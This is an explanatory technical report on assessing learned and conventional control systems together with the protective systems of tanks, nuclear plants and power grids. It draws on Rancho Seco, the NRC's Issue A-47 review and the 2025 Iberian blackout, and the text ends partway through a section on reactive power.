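# Assessing learned controllers together with the protective systems of critical infrastructure

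## Control systems, protective systems and learned controllers

Power grids, nuclear reactors, chemical plants and data centres rely on two kinds of automation. Control systems keep quantities such as grid frequency, temperature or the level of liquid in a tank near their targets from minute to minute. Protective systems stay idle most of the time and act when a process crosses a limit, usually by shutting equipment down or disconnecting it. Engineers normally build and assess only the protective system as safety equipment. They give the control system no safety duty and treat its failures as events the protective system must handle.

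Some operators now use control software that learned its behaviour from data or simulation. This raises the question of whether engineers can still assess the protective system by itself or should analyse the controller, the protective system and the process together. The terms for discussing this question come from process safety, and one small piece of plant is enough to introduce them.

### A heated tank

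A control system is automation that keeps a process near its target in normal operation and has no safety duty. For example, cold solvent might flow through a pipe into a tank five metres high, where an electric heater warms it before the plant downstream draws it off. A level controller reads a gauge and adjusts a valve in the inlet pipe to keep the liquid at three metres. The same equipment sets the heater's power.

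A float switch with its own wiring is mounted at 4.5 metres. When the liquid lifts the float, the switch closes a second inlet valve, which the controller cannot move. The switch, its wiring and the second valve form a protective system, separate equipment that brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. Its automatic action is called a trip.

A demand is a situation in which the protective system must act to prevent harm, here an overflow. It may arise because the gauge reads low and the controller keeps filling a full tank, or because the control valve sticks open. In 2009 the UK's Process Safety Leadership Group, a joint body of industry and regulators, worked through a similar vessel in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. It used a demand tree, in which the analyst writes the hazardous event at the top of a page and repeatedly asks how it could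 happen, during start-up and maintenance as well as normal running, until each branch ends in a cause whose frequency an engineer can estimate. The analyst leaves protective measures off the tree, partly because this makes it easier to notice causes that nothing protects against. One branch for the group's vessel ends in a low-level trip that closes the outlet by mistake, so one protective device can create a demand on another.

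Coverage is the share of demands in which the protective system prevents the harm. The probability of failure on demand is one minus coverage. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for sites with major accident hazards, distinguishes two things that coverage depends on. Availability means that the equipment is ready to work when the demand comes, and performance means that it acts in time under all the conditions that matter. Suppose the tank's shut-off valve takes a minute to close and the inflow continues until it does. If the level is rising at 5 millimetres a second, the liquid rises another 30 centimetres and stops at 4.8 metres. At 10 millimetres a second, it rises 60 centimetres and spills, even though every component worked.

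Independence is the property that the failure or action of one system does not make another more likely to fail. It is usually lost through a common-cause failure, in which a single fault disables several systems at once. A petrol tank at the Buncefield depot, north of London, had both a gauge and an independent high-level switch on the night of 10 December 2005. The gauge stuck at 3.05 in the morning, according to *Buncefield*, the account by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major-hazard sites in England and Wales. Three alarms took their reading from that gauge, so the one fault disabled all three. The switch failed separately, because contractors had installed it without the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position. Petrol was spilling from the roof vents by 5.37, and the vapour exploded soon after six.

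### Why engineers keep the two apart

A controller has to handle start-up, shutdown, changes of feed and drifting equipment, and its owner wants it to do all this cheaply. The tank's protective system only has to detect whether the liquid has reached 4.5 metres, and an engineer can examine a float switch and a valve far more thoroughly than all of a plant's control software.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) analyses this arrangement formally. One channel is conventionally engineered and presumed to contain faults. The other, through "extreme simplicity and extensive analysis", supports a plausible claim that it contains none. Separating the channels lets engineers make this claim for the small one, though nobody could make it for the large, changeable one. It also lets them keep changes to the small channel rare, which matters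 because every change to safety equipment means verifying it again. American reactors follow the same division. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Item A-47* describes control systems on which no safety function relies.

The controller then stays outside the safety standard, but HSE does not let a site claim a rate below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every eleven years, for a control system without a safety duty. If a site needs a lower rate to show that the risk is tolerable, the system is by definition safety-related and must be built as such. For high-integrity protection, the lowest rate a site can claim is 10⁻⁹ per hour, ten thousand times lower. HSE also asks the designer to identify the controller's dangerous failure modes and ensure that its failures do not place a demand rate on the protection that the design did not anticipate.

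Separate assessment examines the protective system on its own, with fixed assumptions about what the controller can do. Joint assessment analyses or tests the controller, protective system and process as one system.

### The sum behind separate assessment

Separate assessment rests on a multiplication:

accident rate = demand rate × (1 − coverage)

If every dangerous failure of a controller at HSE's limit becomes a demand on the tank's trip, the trip receives 0.088 demands a year. With a coverage of 0.99, the trip misses 1% of these demands, so the tank overflows 0.00088 times a year, or once in about 1,100 years. When a plant has several layers of protection, engineers also multiply by the fraction of demands that each additional layer misses.

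*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) explains why this is attractive for self-driving cars, where a separate monitor watches a learned driver. Estimating the demand rate and the coverage separately takes much less testing than measuring the accident rate directly. After a change to the driver, testers would only need to measure the new demand rate and combine it with the old coverage. The paper then calls this solution illusory because coverage depends on the controller as well as on the monitor, citing Popov and Strigini's *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* (2010).

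The dependence becomes visible once the demands are sorted by kind. Let λ_k be the yearly rate of demands of kind k, and c_k the protection's coverage for that kind. Then:

accident rate = sum over all kinds k of λ_k × (1 − c_k)

The protection and the physics of the tank determine each c_k. The controller determines the rates λ_k, since a disturbance becomes a demand only if the controller causes it or fails to correct it. If every c_k is the same, or if the kinds of demand always arrive in the same proportions, the sum reduces to the simple product. Otherwise, a single coverage figure is an average over the demands that one particular controller produced.

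Some invented numbers for the tank show the effect. In slow overfills, the trip has plenty of time to act, and its coverage is 0.999. In fast overfills, the level rises at about 8 millimetres a second, so a slightly slow valve is enough to cause a spill, and coverage is 0.9.

| Controller | Slow demands per year | Fast demands per year | Average coverage | Overflows per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
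| Old | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0011 |
| New | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.0020 |

The new controller causes roughly a third as many demands as the old one, but the tank overflows almost twice as often. An engineer who kept the old coverage of 0.99 would have predicted 0.0004 overflows a year, a fifth of the true figure. HSE's limit on credit for the controller would help somewhat by holding the assumed demand rate at 0.088 a year, but the prediction would still be less than half the true figure. The limit guards against optimism about the total number of demands, whereas the error here comes from assuming that the mix of demands stays the same.

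A bounding analysis keeps the calculation separate from the controller's actual behaviour by showing that protection is adequate for the worst the controller could do. For the tank, the engineer could apply the worst coverage, 0.9, to every demand. If demands total less than 0.088 a year, the tank then overflows at most 0.0088 times a year under any mix of the two kinds of demand. That bound is ten times the figure from the simple product and may be too weak to be useful. Changing the plant can work better. If the inlet pipe is too narrow to raise the level faster than 5 millimetres a second, no controller can produce a fast overfill.

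### Five ways a controller can undermine protection

A controller with no safety duty, and no access to the trip's wiring, can still make the protection fail:

1. It creates demands that are more severe or more frequent than the protection was designed for. A controller that refills the tank in short bursts sends the level past the switch at 10 millimetres a second, and the shut-off valve closes too late.
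2. It shares a component with the protection. If controller and trip read the same gauge and it sticks at two metres, the controller keeps filling and the trip never acts.
3. It keeps acting against the protection after a trip. The trip shuts off the cold feed, and the controller holds the heater at the power that the feed required until the solvent boils and froths over the rim.
4. People switch the protection off, or loosen it, so that the controller can run. Operators who are tired of trips during refilling move the float switch up to 4.9 metres, which leaves the valve too little time to close.
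5. Its behaviour changes, and the mix of demands changes with it. After an update the controller corrects the slow overfills that the trip used to catch, and most of the remaining ones are fast.

In the formula, bursts of refilling and a changed mix alter the rates λ_k. The shared gauge, the heater left on and the raised switch lower the coverage c_k, and can do so for kinds of demand that the trip used to handle well.

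Process engineers knew about most of these problems long before learned controllers existed. The *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* report notes that sensors and final elements such as valves typically contribute most to a control system's failure rate, which makes them the worst parts for control and protective systems to share. HSE also wants power supplies, cable routes and maintenance procedures to be independent. It wants sites to authorise, record and review every override of a protective system, and to verify after each modification that the safety function still works. HSE is less explicit about changes in the mix of demands. It asks designers to consider the failure modes of non-safety controls as well as their failure rates, and a list of failure modes is a start on a list of kinds of demand, but its numerical limit applies to all demands together.

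The formula also leaves out the harm that protection can do when it acts. Terrosi and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes hard on a false alarm and gets hit from behind. They point out that a controller could learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that trigger a risky emergency action by the monitor. For the tank, the equivalent is a needless trip that cuts the supply to equipment downstream.

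### What a learned controller is

A conventional level controller uses a short formula to move the valve in proportion to the gap between the measured level and the target, usually with a correction for how long the gap has lasted. An engineer tunes two or three constants and can calculate how the tank will respond. A learned controller is a control system whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation. Instead of a short formula, it uses a function, often a neural network, with thousands or millions of numbers set by training.

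Reinforcement learning is one common way to train such a function. At each time step the function receives measurements (level, temperature, flow) and puts out an action (a valve position, a heater setting). A simulator of the tank computes what happens next and returns a reward, a single number that the designer has defined. For the tank the reward might be

r = −(level − 3)² − w × heater power

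where w sets how much energy matters compared with accuracy. The training program looks for the adjustable numbers that give the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the sum of all future rewards, with γ slightly below 1 so that near rewards count for more than distant ones. Early actions are close to random. The program makes an action more likely when the rewards that followed it were better than expected, less likely when they were worse, and repeats this over a great many simulated hours. Much of the work happens in simulation because random valve movements on a real tank would be dangerous.

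The reward above has no term for the high-level trip. If the simulator also omits the trip, the controller will be installed in the plant without having been trained on a shut-off valve closing. Its response will then be whatever the function outputs for measurements that were absent from training.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) credits reinforcement learning with highly effective controllers for complex, nonlinear systems, but warns that relying on them may lead to unstable behaviour and crashes. It also observes that a conventional component has a written functional specification, whereas for a learned one the training examples are the specification. In reinforcement learning, the reward and the simulator take over much of that role. They define good overall performance but do not state what a valve must do when, say, a gauge freezes.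 Verification normally compares a design with its specification, so there is little to verify such a controller against. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) describes the result as a gap between AI methods and conventional safety standards that developers must fill with other arguments. HSE's older guidance already told sites to treat direct process control by a "learning system" as novel and to assess the risks accordingly.

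Learned controllers also change often. Operators have good reason to retrain them after collecting another season of data, and the National Academies committee considers repeated data collection and retraining necessary wherever a system will keep meeting new situations. Engineers retune conventional controllers too, but they can record that one constant went from 2 to 3 and work out the consequences. Retraining can change every number in the network at once, and Terrosi and colleagues note that it leaves no documentation of the change that could directly support verification. Strict version control, which the IET recommends for data and training tools as well as code, records which controller is running but does not show how it will behave in an overfill.

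That behaviour is hard to test because the relevant conditions are rare. The National Academies committee explains that statistical learning keeps average error low by accepting worse performance on uncommon cases in return for better performance on common ones. Demands on protection are among the rarest events at a plant. At the old controller's rate of 0.11 demands a year, ten years of records from the tank would contain about one. A simulator can produce as many overfills as the designer wants, but how well the controller's learned responses carry over to the plant depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces a sticking valve or boiling solvent. The plant has hardly any measurements of those conditions to check the simulator against.

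## Non-safety controls in US nuclear plants: Rancho Seco and the 1980s review

Through much of the 1980s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) studied the conventional control systems of nuclear plants together with their protective systems. It examined whether the control systems could fail in ways that the designers of reactor protection had not planned for. The review was still under way on 26 December 1985, when one of these control systems lost power at Rancho Seco, a nuclear plant about 25 miles south-east of Sacramento.

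### Twenty-six minutes at Rancho Seco

Rancho Seco had a pressurised-water reactor, in which pumps circulated water, the coolant, through the core at a pressure high enough to prevent boiling. The hot coolant passed through steam generators, where it boiled a separate stream of water called feedwater, and the steam drove a turbine. If the steam generators in such a plant receive too little feedwater, the coolant heats up and its pressure rises. If they receive too much, or if steam escapes too freely, the coolant cools, shrinks and loses pressure.

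Rancho Seco's integrated control system, which had no safety duty, adjusted the reactor, the feedwater and the turbine together so that steam production matched the demand for electricity. Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's designer, had first used the system in fossil-fuelled power stations. According to the NRC's *Loss of Integrated Control System Power and Overcooling Transient at Rancho Seco* (1986), Westinghouse and General Electric plants used several electrically separate controllers for the same work. When one of those failed, the others tended to steady the plant, but a failure of the integrated system could spread to everything it controlled.

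The plant was running at 76% power at 4:14 a.m. when a faulty power-supply monitor opened two switches and cut off the control system's direct current, according to the NRC's *Precursor Description Sheet*. Steam and feedwater valves changed position, and operators could no longer move them from the control room. The Los Angeles Times, in *Operators Not Ready*, reported that a built-in safety feature had moved valves to half open. The main feedwater pumps slowed to minimum speed. According to the *Description and Resolution of Issues Regarding the December 26 1985 Reactor Trip*, this loss of feedwater caused pressure in the reactor to rise until the protective system tripped it.

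After the trip, the problem changed from too little cooling to too much. A shut-down reactor produces only decay heat, from radioactive material in the fuel, and this one produced little because the plant had just finished a two-day outage. Auxiliary feedwater pumps had started automatically and were feeding the steam generators, while steam leaving through the open valves carried heat away. The coolant temperature fell by more than 100°F (56°C) in the first seven minutes. The pressuriser, a tank that regulates coolant pressure, ran empty, and a small bubble formed at the top of the reactor vessel. Low pressure then triggered the plant's emergency systems, as designed.

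Pressure fell to about 1,064 pounds per square inch, then began to rise while the coolant was still getting colder. This took the reactor into the range of conditions that Babcock & Wilcox associated with pressurised thermal shock. Years of neutron bombardment make reactor vessel steel more brittle. Sudden cooling stretches the vessel's inner wall and pressure adds to the stress, so an existing crack could grow. Hanauer (1982), in *Approval of Task Action Plan (TAP) A-47 Safety Implications of Control Systems*, had already described how protection can contribute to this. When a reactor overcools, it loses pressure, which triggers emergency water injection. The injection then raises the pressure again while the vessel is cold.

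Operators went out to close the valves by handwheel. They isolated the open steam valves, then struggled with the two valves that regulated auxiliary feedwater. They shut one, but the other broke and stayed open, and the manual isolation valve on the same line had stuck. Both auxiliary pumps kept filling one steam generator until water overflowed into the steam lines, which had no isolation valves at this plant. About 26 minutes after the trip, operators restored power by reclosing the two switches in their cabinet. This let them close the remaining valve from the control room, and the cooling stopped. The coolant temperature had fallen by 180°F (100°C). Someone had also shut the last suction valve of a pump supplying make-up water to the reactor, destroying the pump. No significant amount of radioactivity left the site.

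The reactor trip, the emergency actuation and the automatic start of the auxiliary pumps all worked. They guard against a core that is too hot or short of water. After the trip, the danger was overcooling of the reactor vessel, and no automatic action closed the valves causing it. The auxiliary pumps were part of the plant's protection, but their flow passed through valves that the failed controller positioned. The controller therefore undermined protection in two of the five ways: it created an unusually severe demand, and it kept acting against the protection after the trip by leaving valves open. The NRC's *Rancho Seco Loss of ICS Power* (2008), a training chapter, treats the event as an overheating followed by an overcooling with the same cause.

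The investigators thought people should have expected the 1985 event. In March 1978 a dropped light bulb had cut power to part of the instrumentation at the same plant. The integrated control system kept running but acted on faulty inputs and closed feedwater valves, and the reactor overcooled severely. A later NRC analysis of that incident described the specific vulnerability as already corrected. In 1985 the controller itself lost power, and the plant overcooled in a different way. The NRC's *IE Information Notice No. 86-04* (1986) informed every licensed plant of the new event five weeks later but required no action.

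### What the separation rules cover

US federal licensing regulations already covered connections between control and protection systems. General Design Criterion 24 requires the two to be separate enough that if a control component fails, or a shared component fails or is out of service, the remaining protection still meets all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence.

IEEE 279, the 1971 industry standard for reactor protection, also covers the case where one random failure makes the controller create a demand and disables one of the channels that should respond to it. The remaining channels must then provide protection even if a second random failure disables one of them. Its successor, IEEE 603, replaces the first random failure with a single credible event and all its consequences, and requires the designer to provide channels or equipment that this event cannot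 affect.

These rules keep a controller's failures from disabling protection, but they don't limit how severe a demand the controller can create or require protection against every hazard it can cause. At Rancho Seco, the trip and the emergency actuation both still worked after the control system was lost, as separation is meant to ensure, but the reactor cooled by 180°F in 26 minutes.

Szukiewicz, in *Evaluation of Safety Implications of Control Systems in LWR Nuclear Power Plants* (1988), explains that the general design criteria did not apply to non-safety controls. NRC licensing staff audited these controls case by case, in less depth than they reviewed safety equipment. They checked that the controls were separate from protection systems and that a failed controller could not cause anything worse than the bounding accidents in the plant's safety analysis report. The claim that controller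 failures stayed within the bounding analysis therefore rested on a partial inspection. Szukiewicz acknowledges that an audit might miss control failures that make an accident more severe than calculated.

### Issue A-47 as a method of joint analysis

The NRC had listed this gap as number A-47 among its "unresolved safety issues." The 1982 plan was to identify every non-safety control system whose failure could make an accident worse than the safety analysis assumed, or could keep protective systems or operators from acting in time. A draft report was expected by January 1984 but came out in April 1988.

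The study used one plant from each of the four US reactor suppliers. Idaho National Engineering Laboratory examined Browns Ferry (General Electric) and H. B. Robinson (Westinghouse), and Oak Ridge National Laboratory examined Oconee (Babcock & Wilcox) and Calvert Cliffs (Combustion Engineering). The NRC chose plants with good documentation, and expected older designs to be more likely to reveal weaknesses.

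Analysts began with hazards: overfilling a steam generator or reactor vessel, overcooling the vessel, overheating the core, and anything else that exceeded the safety analysis. They also set numerical thresholds. For example, they counted cooling by more than 100°F in an hour as potentially significant, and Rancho Seco cooled by more than that in seven minutes.

The laboratories then did a failure mode and effects analysis of all the major systems at each plant. In this method, an analyst lists the ways each system can fail (a valve sticks open, a sensor reads low, an air supply fails) and works out how each failure affects the rest of the plant. The laboratories first analyzed whole systems, dropped those that could not contribute to a listed hazard, and looked for component faults only in the systems that remained.

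Such a list cannot show how quickly water reaches a steam line, or whether a trip acts first. The laboratories therefore ran computer models that contained the reactor, the steam plant, the main control systems and the automatic logic of the protective systems. For Oconee, Oak Ridge coupled an analogue model of the integrated control system to a digital model of the reactor. Analysts compared selected results with plant data and independent calculations. *Analysis of the rancho seco overcooling event using PCTRAN* later gave this kind of modelling some support, reporting that a personal-computer simulation reproduced the 1985 event. The support is limited because that test began with a known failure, while the A-47 analysts also had to find the failures.

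No laboratory could simulate every combination of faults, so analysts relied partly on bounding. They simulated several failures at once, including some very unlikely combinations, and sometimes disabled protective equipment as well. If the plant withstood the failures, they could skip the milder combinations. If it did not, they then examined whether the combination was credible and how often it might occur.

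To connect the models to real plants, reviewers also searched reports of control and instrument failures from 1969 to 1985, and a team from the University of California at Los Angeles visited seven plants to read station records. Pacific Northwest Laboratory then did a probabilistic risk analysis of the significant sequences. The laboratory combined each sequence's frequency with its chance of leading to core damage, and estimated how much plant modifications would cost and how much they would reduce the risk.

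### From a leaking pipe to an overfilled reactor

One of the Browns Ferry scenarios includes all these steps. Browns Ferry has boiling-water reactors, in which water boils inside the reactor vessel and the steam goes straight to the turbine. A feedwater controller keeps the vessel's water level near its target. If the level rises too far, water enters the steam lines and can overstress the pipes. A high-level trip is supposed to stop the feedwater pumps before this happens.

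The trip has three level sensors and acts when two of them read high, so a single faulty sensor can neither disable it nor set it off. Each sensor has an independent power supply. An assessment of the trip's electrical design would have found little to criticise.

The feedwater system met the overfill criterion in the system-level analysis, so the Idaho team looked for component faults. Two of the three sensors measured the level through the same sensing line, a small pipe connected to the vessel. If that pipe leaks or breaks, both sensors read falsely low. The false readings raise the feedwater flow and also keep the trip from acting, because only one sensor can still read high.

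The team listed other mechanisms with the same result. A maintenance error could affect two sensors at once, two sensors could fail independently, or the circuit that sets the pump speed could fail together with two of the high-level trips.

Analysts simulated the reactor at 67% of full load and assumed that operators would do nothing for ten minutes. In the three overfill scenarios at Browns Ferry, water began to enter the steam lines after 20 to 300 seconds. The historical search had found three reactor overfills at boiling-water plants, all in the early 1970s, at units that did not yet have a high-level trip.

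The estimated frequency was 3.4 × 10⁻³ overfills per reactor per year, or about one every 290 years. That figure includes a probability of 0.52 that operators fail to stop the pumps in time. Dividing by 0.52 gives about 6.5 × 10⁻³ occasions per reactor per year on which feedwater surges, the trip cannot respond, and only the operators can prevent an overfill.

Assessing the controls and the trip separately would greatly underestimate the rate of overfills here. If an analyst took those 6.5 × 10⁻³ surges a year as the demand rate, credited the trip with a coverage of 0.99, and kept the same figure for the operators, the result would be 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ overfills a year, which is a hundred times too low. The trip's coverage for this kind of demand is zero, because the fault that causes the demand also disables the trip.

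The clause in IEEE 279 covers almost exactly this case, and the shared pipe would have violated it if the clause had applied to the trip at Browns Ferry. It did not apply because the trip was commercial-grade equipment with no safety classification. Everyone could therefore follow the separation rules for the official protective systems even though the only automatic barrier against overfill shared a pipe with the controller.

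The risk analysis then compared other designs. The laboratory estimated that plants without an automatic trip would overfill about fifteen times as often. Adding sensors to an existing trip brought little benefit. Szukiewicz notes that the three boiling-water plants without a trip had done better than estimated because their operators played a larger part in controlling feedwater.

### What the review found and what the NRC required

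The table shows the main overfill scenario for each of the other reference plants, as Szukiewicz reports it. The Calvert Cliffs scenario follows a reactor trip, and the others begin with the reactor at power.

| Reference plant | Automatic protection against too much main feedwater | Chance that operators fail to intervene | Estimated overfills per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry | Commercial-grade pump trip; two of its three sensors share a pipe | 0.52 | 3.4 × 10⁻³ |
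| H. B. Robinson | Safety-grade pump trip with three sensors | 0.5 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Oconee | Pump trip that a single failure can disable | 0.7 | 6 × 10⁻³ |
| Calvert Cliffs | No pump trip on high level | 0.1 | 9 × 10⁻³ |

Three of the four estimates are within a factor of three, and the estimate for Robinson, the Westinghouse plant, is about 100,000 times lower. Robinson's safety-grade trip surely accounts for much of the difference, but the figure is hard to believe. If dangerous overfeeds occurred once a century, the trip could miss only six in a million for the estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ to hold. The mechanisms listed for Robinson combine separate faults and include no maintenance error that affects several channels together, though the same laboratory had included one for Browns Ferry.

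Robinson also had a more likely overfill sequence. At very low power, a control fault could send too much main feedwater to a steam generator. The high-level trip would stop the main pumps, which would automatically start the auxiliary pumps, and these could then overfill the generator unless operators intervened. The estimated frequency of this sequence was 10⁻⁴ a year, over 3,000 times that of the sequence in which the trip fails. Identifying a sequence in which a successful trip leads to overfill requires analyzing control, trip and auxiliary feedwater together.

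Szukiewicz concludes that overfilling and overcooling could be more severe than earlier analyses had assumed. The review, which analyzed control and protection systems together, also found a few ways control failures could lead to overheating and overpressure. The existing safety analyses bounded nearly all the other control failures, as long as the protection systems stayed intact.

The NRC acted on these findings in Generic Letter 89-19, which it sent to licensees on 20 September 1989. It recommended that plants provide systems to prevent overfill and stop steam generators from boiling dry, write regular checks of these systems into procedures and technical specifications, and revise some emergency procedures for small coolant leaks. The NRC thought most plants already had substantial protection and aimed the improvements at the rest.

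These remedies left the controllers outside the safety rules. The NRC analyzed the controllers and protection together to find which demands the protection had to meet, then fixed or checked the protection. This was a much smaller burden than making every feedwater controller a safety system, but the conclusions hold only while the controllers keep producing the kinds of demands the analysis found.

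### The assumption that protection survives

To keep the work manageable, the study assumed that no failure of a non-safety controller would disable both redundant trains of a safety-grade protective system. Szukiewicz defends this assumption on the grounds that the rules require separation, staff audit it, and the search of operating records found no counterexample. The defence is partly circular, because the review was meant to find what audits had missed. The record search is the better argument, although about fifteen years of data are limited evidence about very rare events.

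The NRC investigated hidden dependencies separately, under Issue A-17 on systems interactions. In a systems interaction, an event in one part of a plant spreads to another through a connection that nobody anticipated. The connection may be a shared component such as a power supply, physical proximity, as when a drain floods the next room, or a false indication that leads an operator to do the wrong thing. The NRC counted a non-safety system degrading a safety system as one of the adverse outcomes.

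For *Survey and Evaluation of System Interaction Events and Sources* (1985), Murphy, Casada and colleagues reviewed more than 4,000 events at US nuclear plants. They judged 235 to be adverse interactions between systems and sorted them into 23 categories, including instrument power failures that affected safety systems. They attribute doubts about existing reviews partly to the practice of examining plants one system at a time, although many systems have to work together. The survey shows that supposedly independent equipment had turned out to be connected fairly often, but not that a control failure ever disabled both trains of protection.

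Despite this, the NRC decided not to require a broad search at every plant. Partlow (1989) explains in *Resolution of Unresolved Safety Issue A-17* that a full search took considerable time and money, and that afterwards nobody could be confident of having found most of the interactions. Partlow expected such interactions to continue and relied on plants to learn from operating events, together with risk assessments and narrower searches. The NRC's *Item A-17* records that the issue closed with no new requirements for licensees.

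This is a serious argument against the most ambitious form of joint assessment. A-47 made more progress because its analysts started from known hazards and worked backwards to the controls. The fallback in A-17, learning from events, suits equipment that stays the same for decades but is less useful for a controller that changes every year, since an incident with last year's version may reveal little about this year's.

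### Where Rancho Seco contradicts the study

The draft report came out more than two years after the accident. It left Rancho Seco's problems mainly to a separate programme run by the owners of Babcock & Wilcox plants, so the accident is a useful check on the study's methods.

The analysts examined overfill by auxiliary feedwater at Oconee but set it aside because they judged that the water would rise slowly enough for operators to notice and stop it. At Rancho Seco, the operators noticed and had 26 minutes to act, but one valve broke and the valve behind it had stuck. The time available was a poor measure of whether they could intervene, because the control failure had also removed their normal means of doing so.

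Oconee also had a different controller. Babcock & Wilcox supplied two generations of its integrated control system, and Rancho Seco had the newer one. The two generations did the same job but differed significantly in how they distributed electrical power, which is what failed in 1985. Szukiewicz says that the review did not compare the two in depth. Its general method for extending results from a reference plant to related plants was to check that their controls were functionally similar and that ratios such as steam-generator volume to feedwater flow were no worse. These ratios are a sound test of how fast a generator fills, but they cannot show how a controller behaves when it loses power.

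The operating record gives another rough check. The report lists three steam-generator overfills at Babcock & Wilcox plants between 1975 and 1985, two at Rancho Seco and one at Oconee. The eight plants of this type had at most about 90 reactor-years of operation in that time, so the rate was at least one overfill per 30 reactor-years. The estimate for Oconee was one per 170 reactor-years or so. Three events are a small sample, and the estimate covers only one route to overfill at one plant. Still, the gap suggests that the routes left out of the estimate mattered at least as much as the one it included.

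### Exclusions and retrained controllers

Szukiewicz states that the study also excludes earthquakes, fires, floods, sabotage, and operators' errors of omission and commission. It does not cover periods when equipment is out of service for testing or maintenance, or the processes by which plants modify and maintain their controls. The original plan was to cover seismic effects and operator action. Other NRC programmes took up some of this work, and the exclusions were probably reasonable for controllers that rarely changed.

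For a controller that its owner retrains, the exclusion of modifications matters most. The failure analysis, simulations and frequencies in A-47 describe particular control systems at a particular time. Retraining produces a different controller under the same name, and the two generations at Oconee and Rancho Seco show that functionally similar control systems can behave differently in abnormal conditions. The NRC took seven years to go from planning A-47 to resolving it, so nobody could repeat the exercise in that form after each round of training.

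The exclusion of maintenance outages also matters, because coverage is lower when a protective channel is out for testing. It matters less if demands on the protective system arrive at the same rate whatever the state of the plant. But a learned controller may produce more demands during outages, because its training data contain few examples of the plant in that condition. Poor control would then tend to coincide with weak protection.

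Operator error matters almost as much. The estimates already depend heavily on operators, whose failure probabilities are between 0.1 and 0.7 in the main overfill scenarios. The analysts derived these figures from the time available and did not consider operators who make matters worse. Operators may take longer to intervene if they cannot tell what the controller's actions are meant to achieve. External events seem less specific to retraining.

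Failure mode and effects analysis also has a gap that appears on no list of exclusions. It covers components that break, with entries such as "valve fails open" or "sensor reads low", but it has no natural entry for a learned controller that runs exactly as built, on healthy hardware, and still chooses a bad action.

The bounding part of A-47 is less vulnerable. A simulation with the feedwater valve wide open gives the same result whether a short circuit or a neural network opened it. If protection copes with the most extreme fixed setting of every valve and pump, that part of the analysis will still hold after a controller is retrained. But a controller might swing a valve back and forth, or reopen it just after a trip resets. Such a sequence could be worse than any fixed position, so protection might not cope with it.

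### Models in which timing matters

In the 2000s the NRC returned to feedwater control because plants were replacing analogue controllers with digital ones. It funded research, led by Ohio State University, on dynamic reliability models, which calculate changes in the plant's physical state and failures of its equipment together. A-47 had used separate lists and simulations. The test case was a digital feedwater controller for a pressurised-water reactor, with a main and a backup computer. The researchers wanted to calculate the probability that the water level in a steam generator would leave its permitted range.

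The order and timing of failures can determine their effect. Suppose a feedwater valve sticks for five minutes while the controller is correcting a low water level. The valve is wide open, so the steam generator may overfill. If the valve sticks a few minutes later, after the controller has throttled the flow, little happens. A list of failures would have the same entry for both cases.

One of the two methods in this work, cell-to-cell mapping, divides the ranges of variables such as level and flow into cells. The state of the system consists of the cell j that the process occupies and the condition n of the equipment, for example "main computer failed, backup working". The model then moves forward in short time steps:

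P(n, j at the next step) = sum over all n′ and j′ of h(n | n′, j′→j) × g(j | j′, n′) × P(n′, j′ now)

The term g is the probability that the process moves from cell j′ to cell j in one step while the equipment is in condition n′. To find it, an analyst starts a simulation from many points in cell j′ and counts how many runs end in cell j. The term h is the probability that the equipment changes from condition n′ to n during that step, and comes mainly from component failure rates. Repeating the calculation gives the probability of an overfill at each moment. The other method, the dynamic flowgraph methodology, works backwards from an unwanted state and finds combinations of earlier conditions that could lead to it over several time steps.

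The controller's behaviour enters through g, while h depends mainly on hardware. After a learned controller is retrained, an analyst could therefore put the new network into the simulator, recompute g and keep most of h. Repeating the joint assessment this way would be far more practical than another review like A-47. It would also capture harmful sequences of valve movements, which an analysis of only the worst fixed setting misses.

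The first difficulty is the number of states. Five process variables with ten ranges each give 100,000 cells, and a hundred equipment conditions bring the total to ten million states. The calculation also assumes that the next state depends only on the present one, so the state must include whatever the controller remembers. For a conventional controller this may be one number, such as the accumulated difference between the measured and target levels, but a recurrent neural network can carry hundreds of numbers from one step to the next, which is too many to divide into cells. The accuracy of the simulator also limits the accuracy of the estimate of g.

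## The Iberian blackout of April 2025: plant controls and protective disconnection

At a nuclear plant, one company owns both the controllers and the protection and can analyse them together, but a power grid has thousands of owners, each of which installs controls and protective relays mainly to look after its own equipment. On 28 April 2025, relays in Spain disconnected one generating plant after another because the voltage was too high, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in about 90 seconds.

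ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts led by engineers from two unaffected operators. The panel published its final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and the first of its kind.

### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage and current on a European grid alternate 50 times a second. If they rise and fall together, all the power flows from generators to users. Coils and capacitors shift them out of step, so some energy flows back and forth without doing useful work. Engineers call this reactive power and measure it in megavars (Mvar). By convention, capacitors produce it and coils absorb it. Producing reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage (Bialek, 2026, *Iberian blackout*).

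A transmission line does both. Its net reactive output is roughly

Q = bV² − xI²

where V is the voltage, I the current, and b and x are constants of the line. The voltage changes little and the current changes a lot, so a lightly loaded line produces reactive power and a heavily loaded one absorbs it. If the current halves, the line's absorption falls to a quarter. Anything that takes load off the lines therefore pushes voltage up.

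A generating plant's controls can deal with reactive power in two ways. Under voltage control, the plant absorbs more when the voltage rises above a target:

absorption = k × (V − target)

At a fixed power factor, it absorbs a constant fraction of the useful power P that it generates:

absorption = P × tan φ

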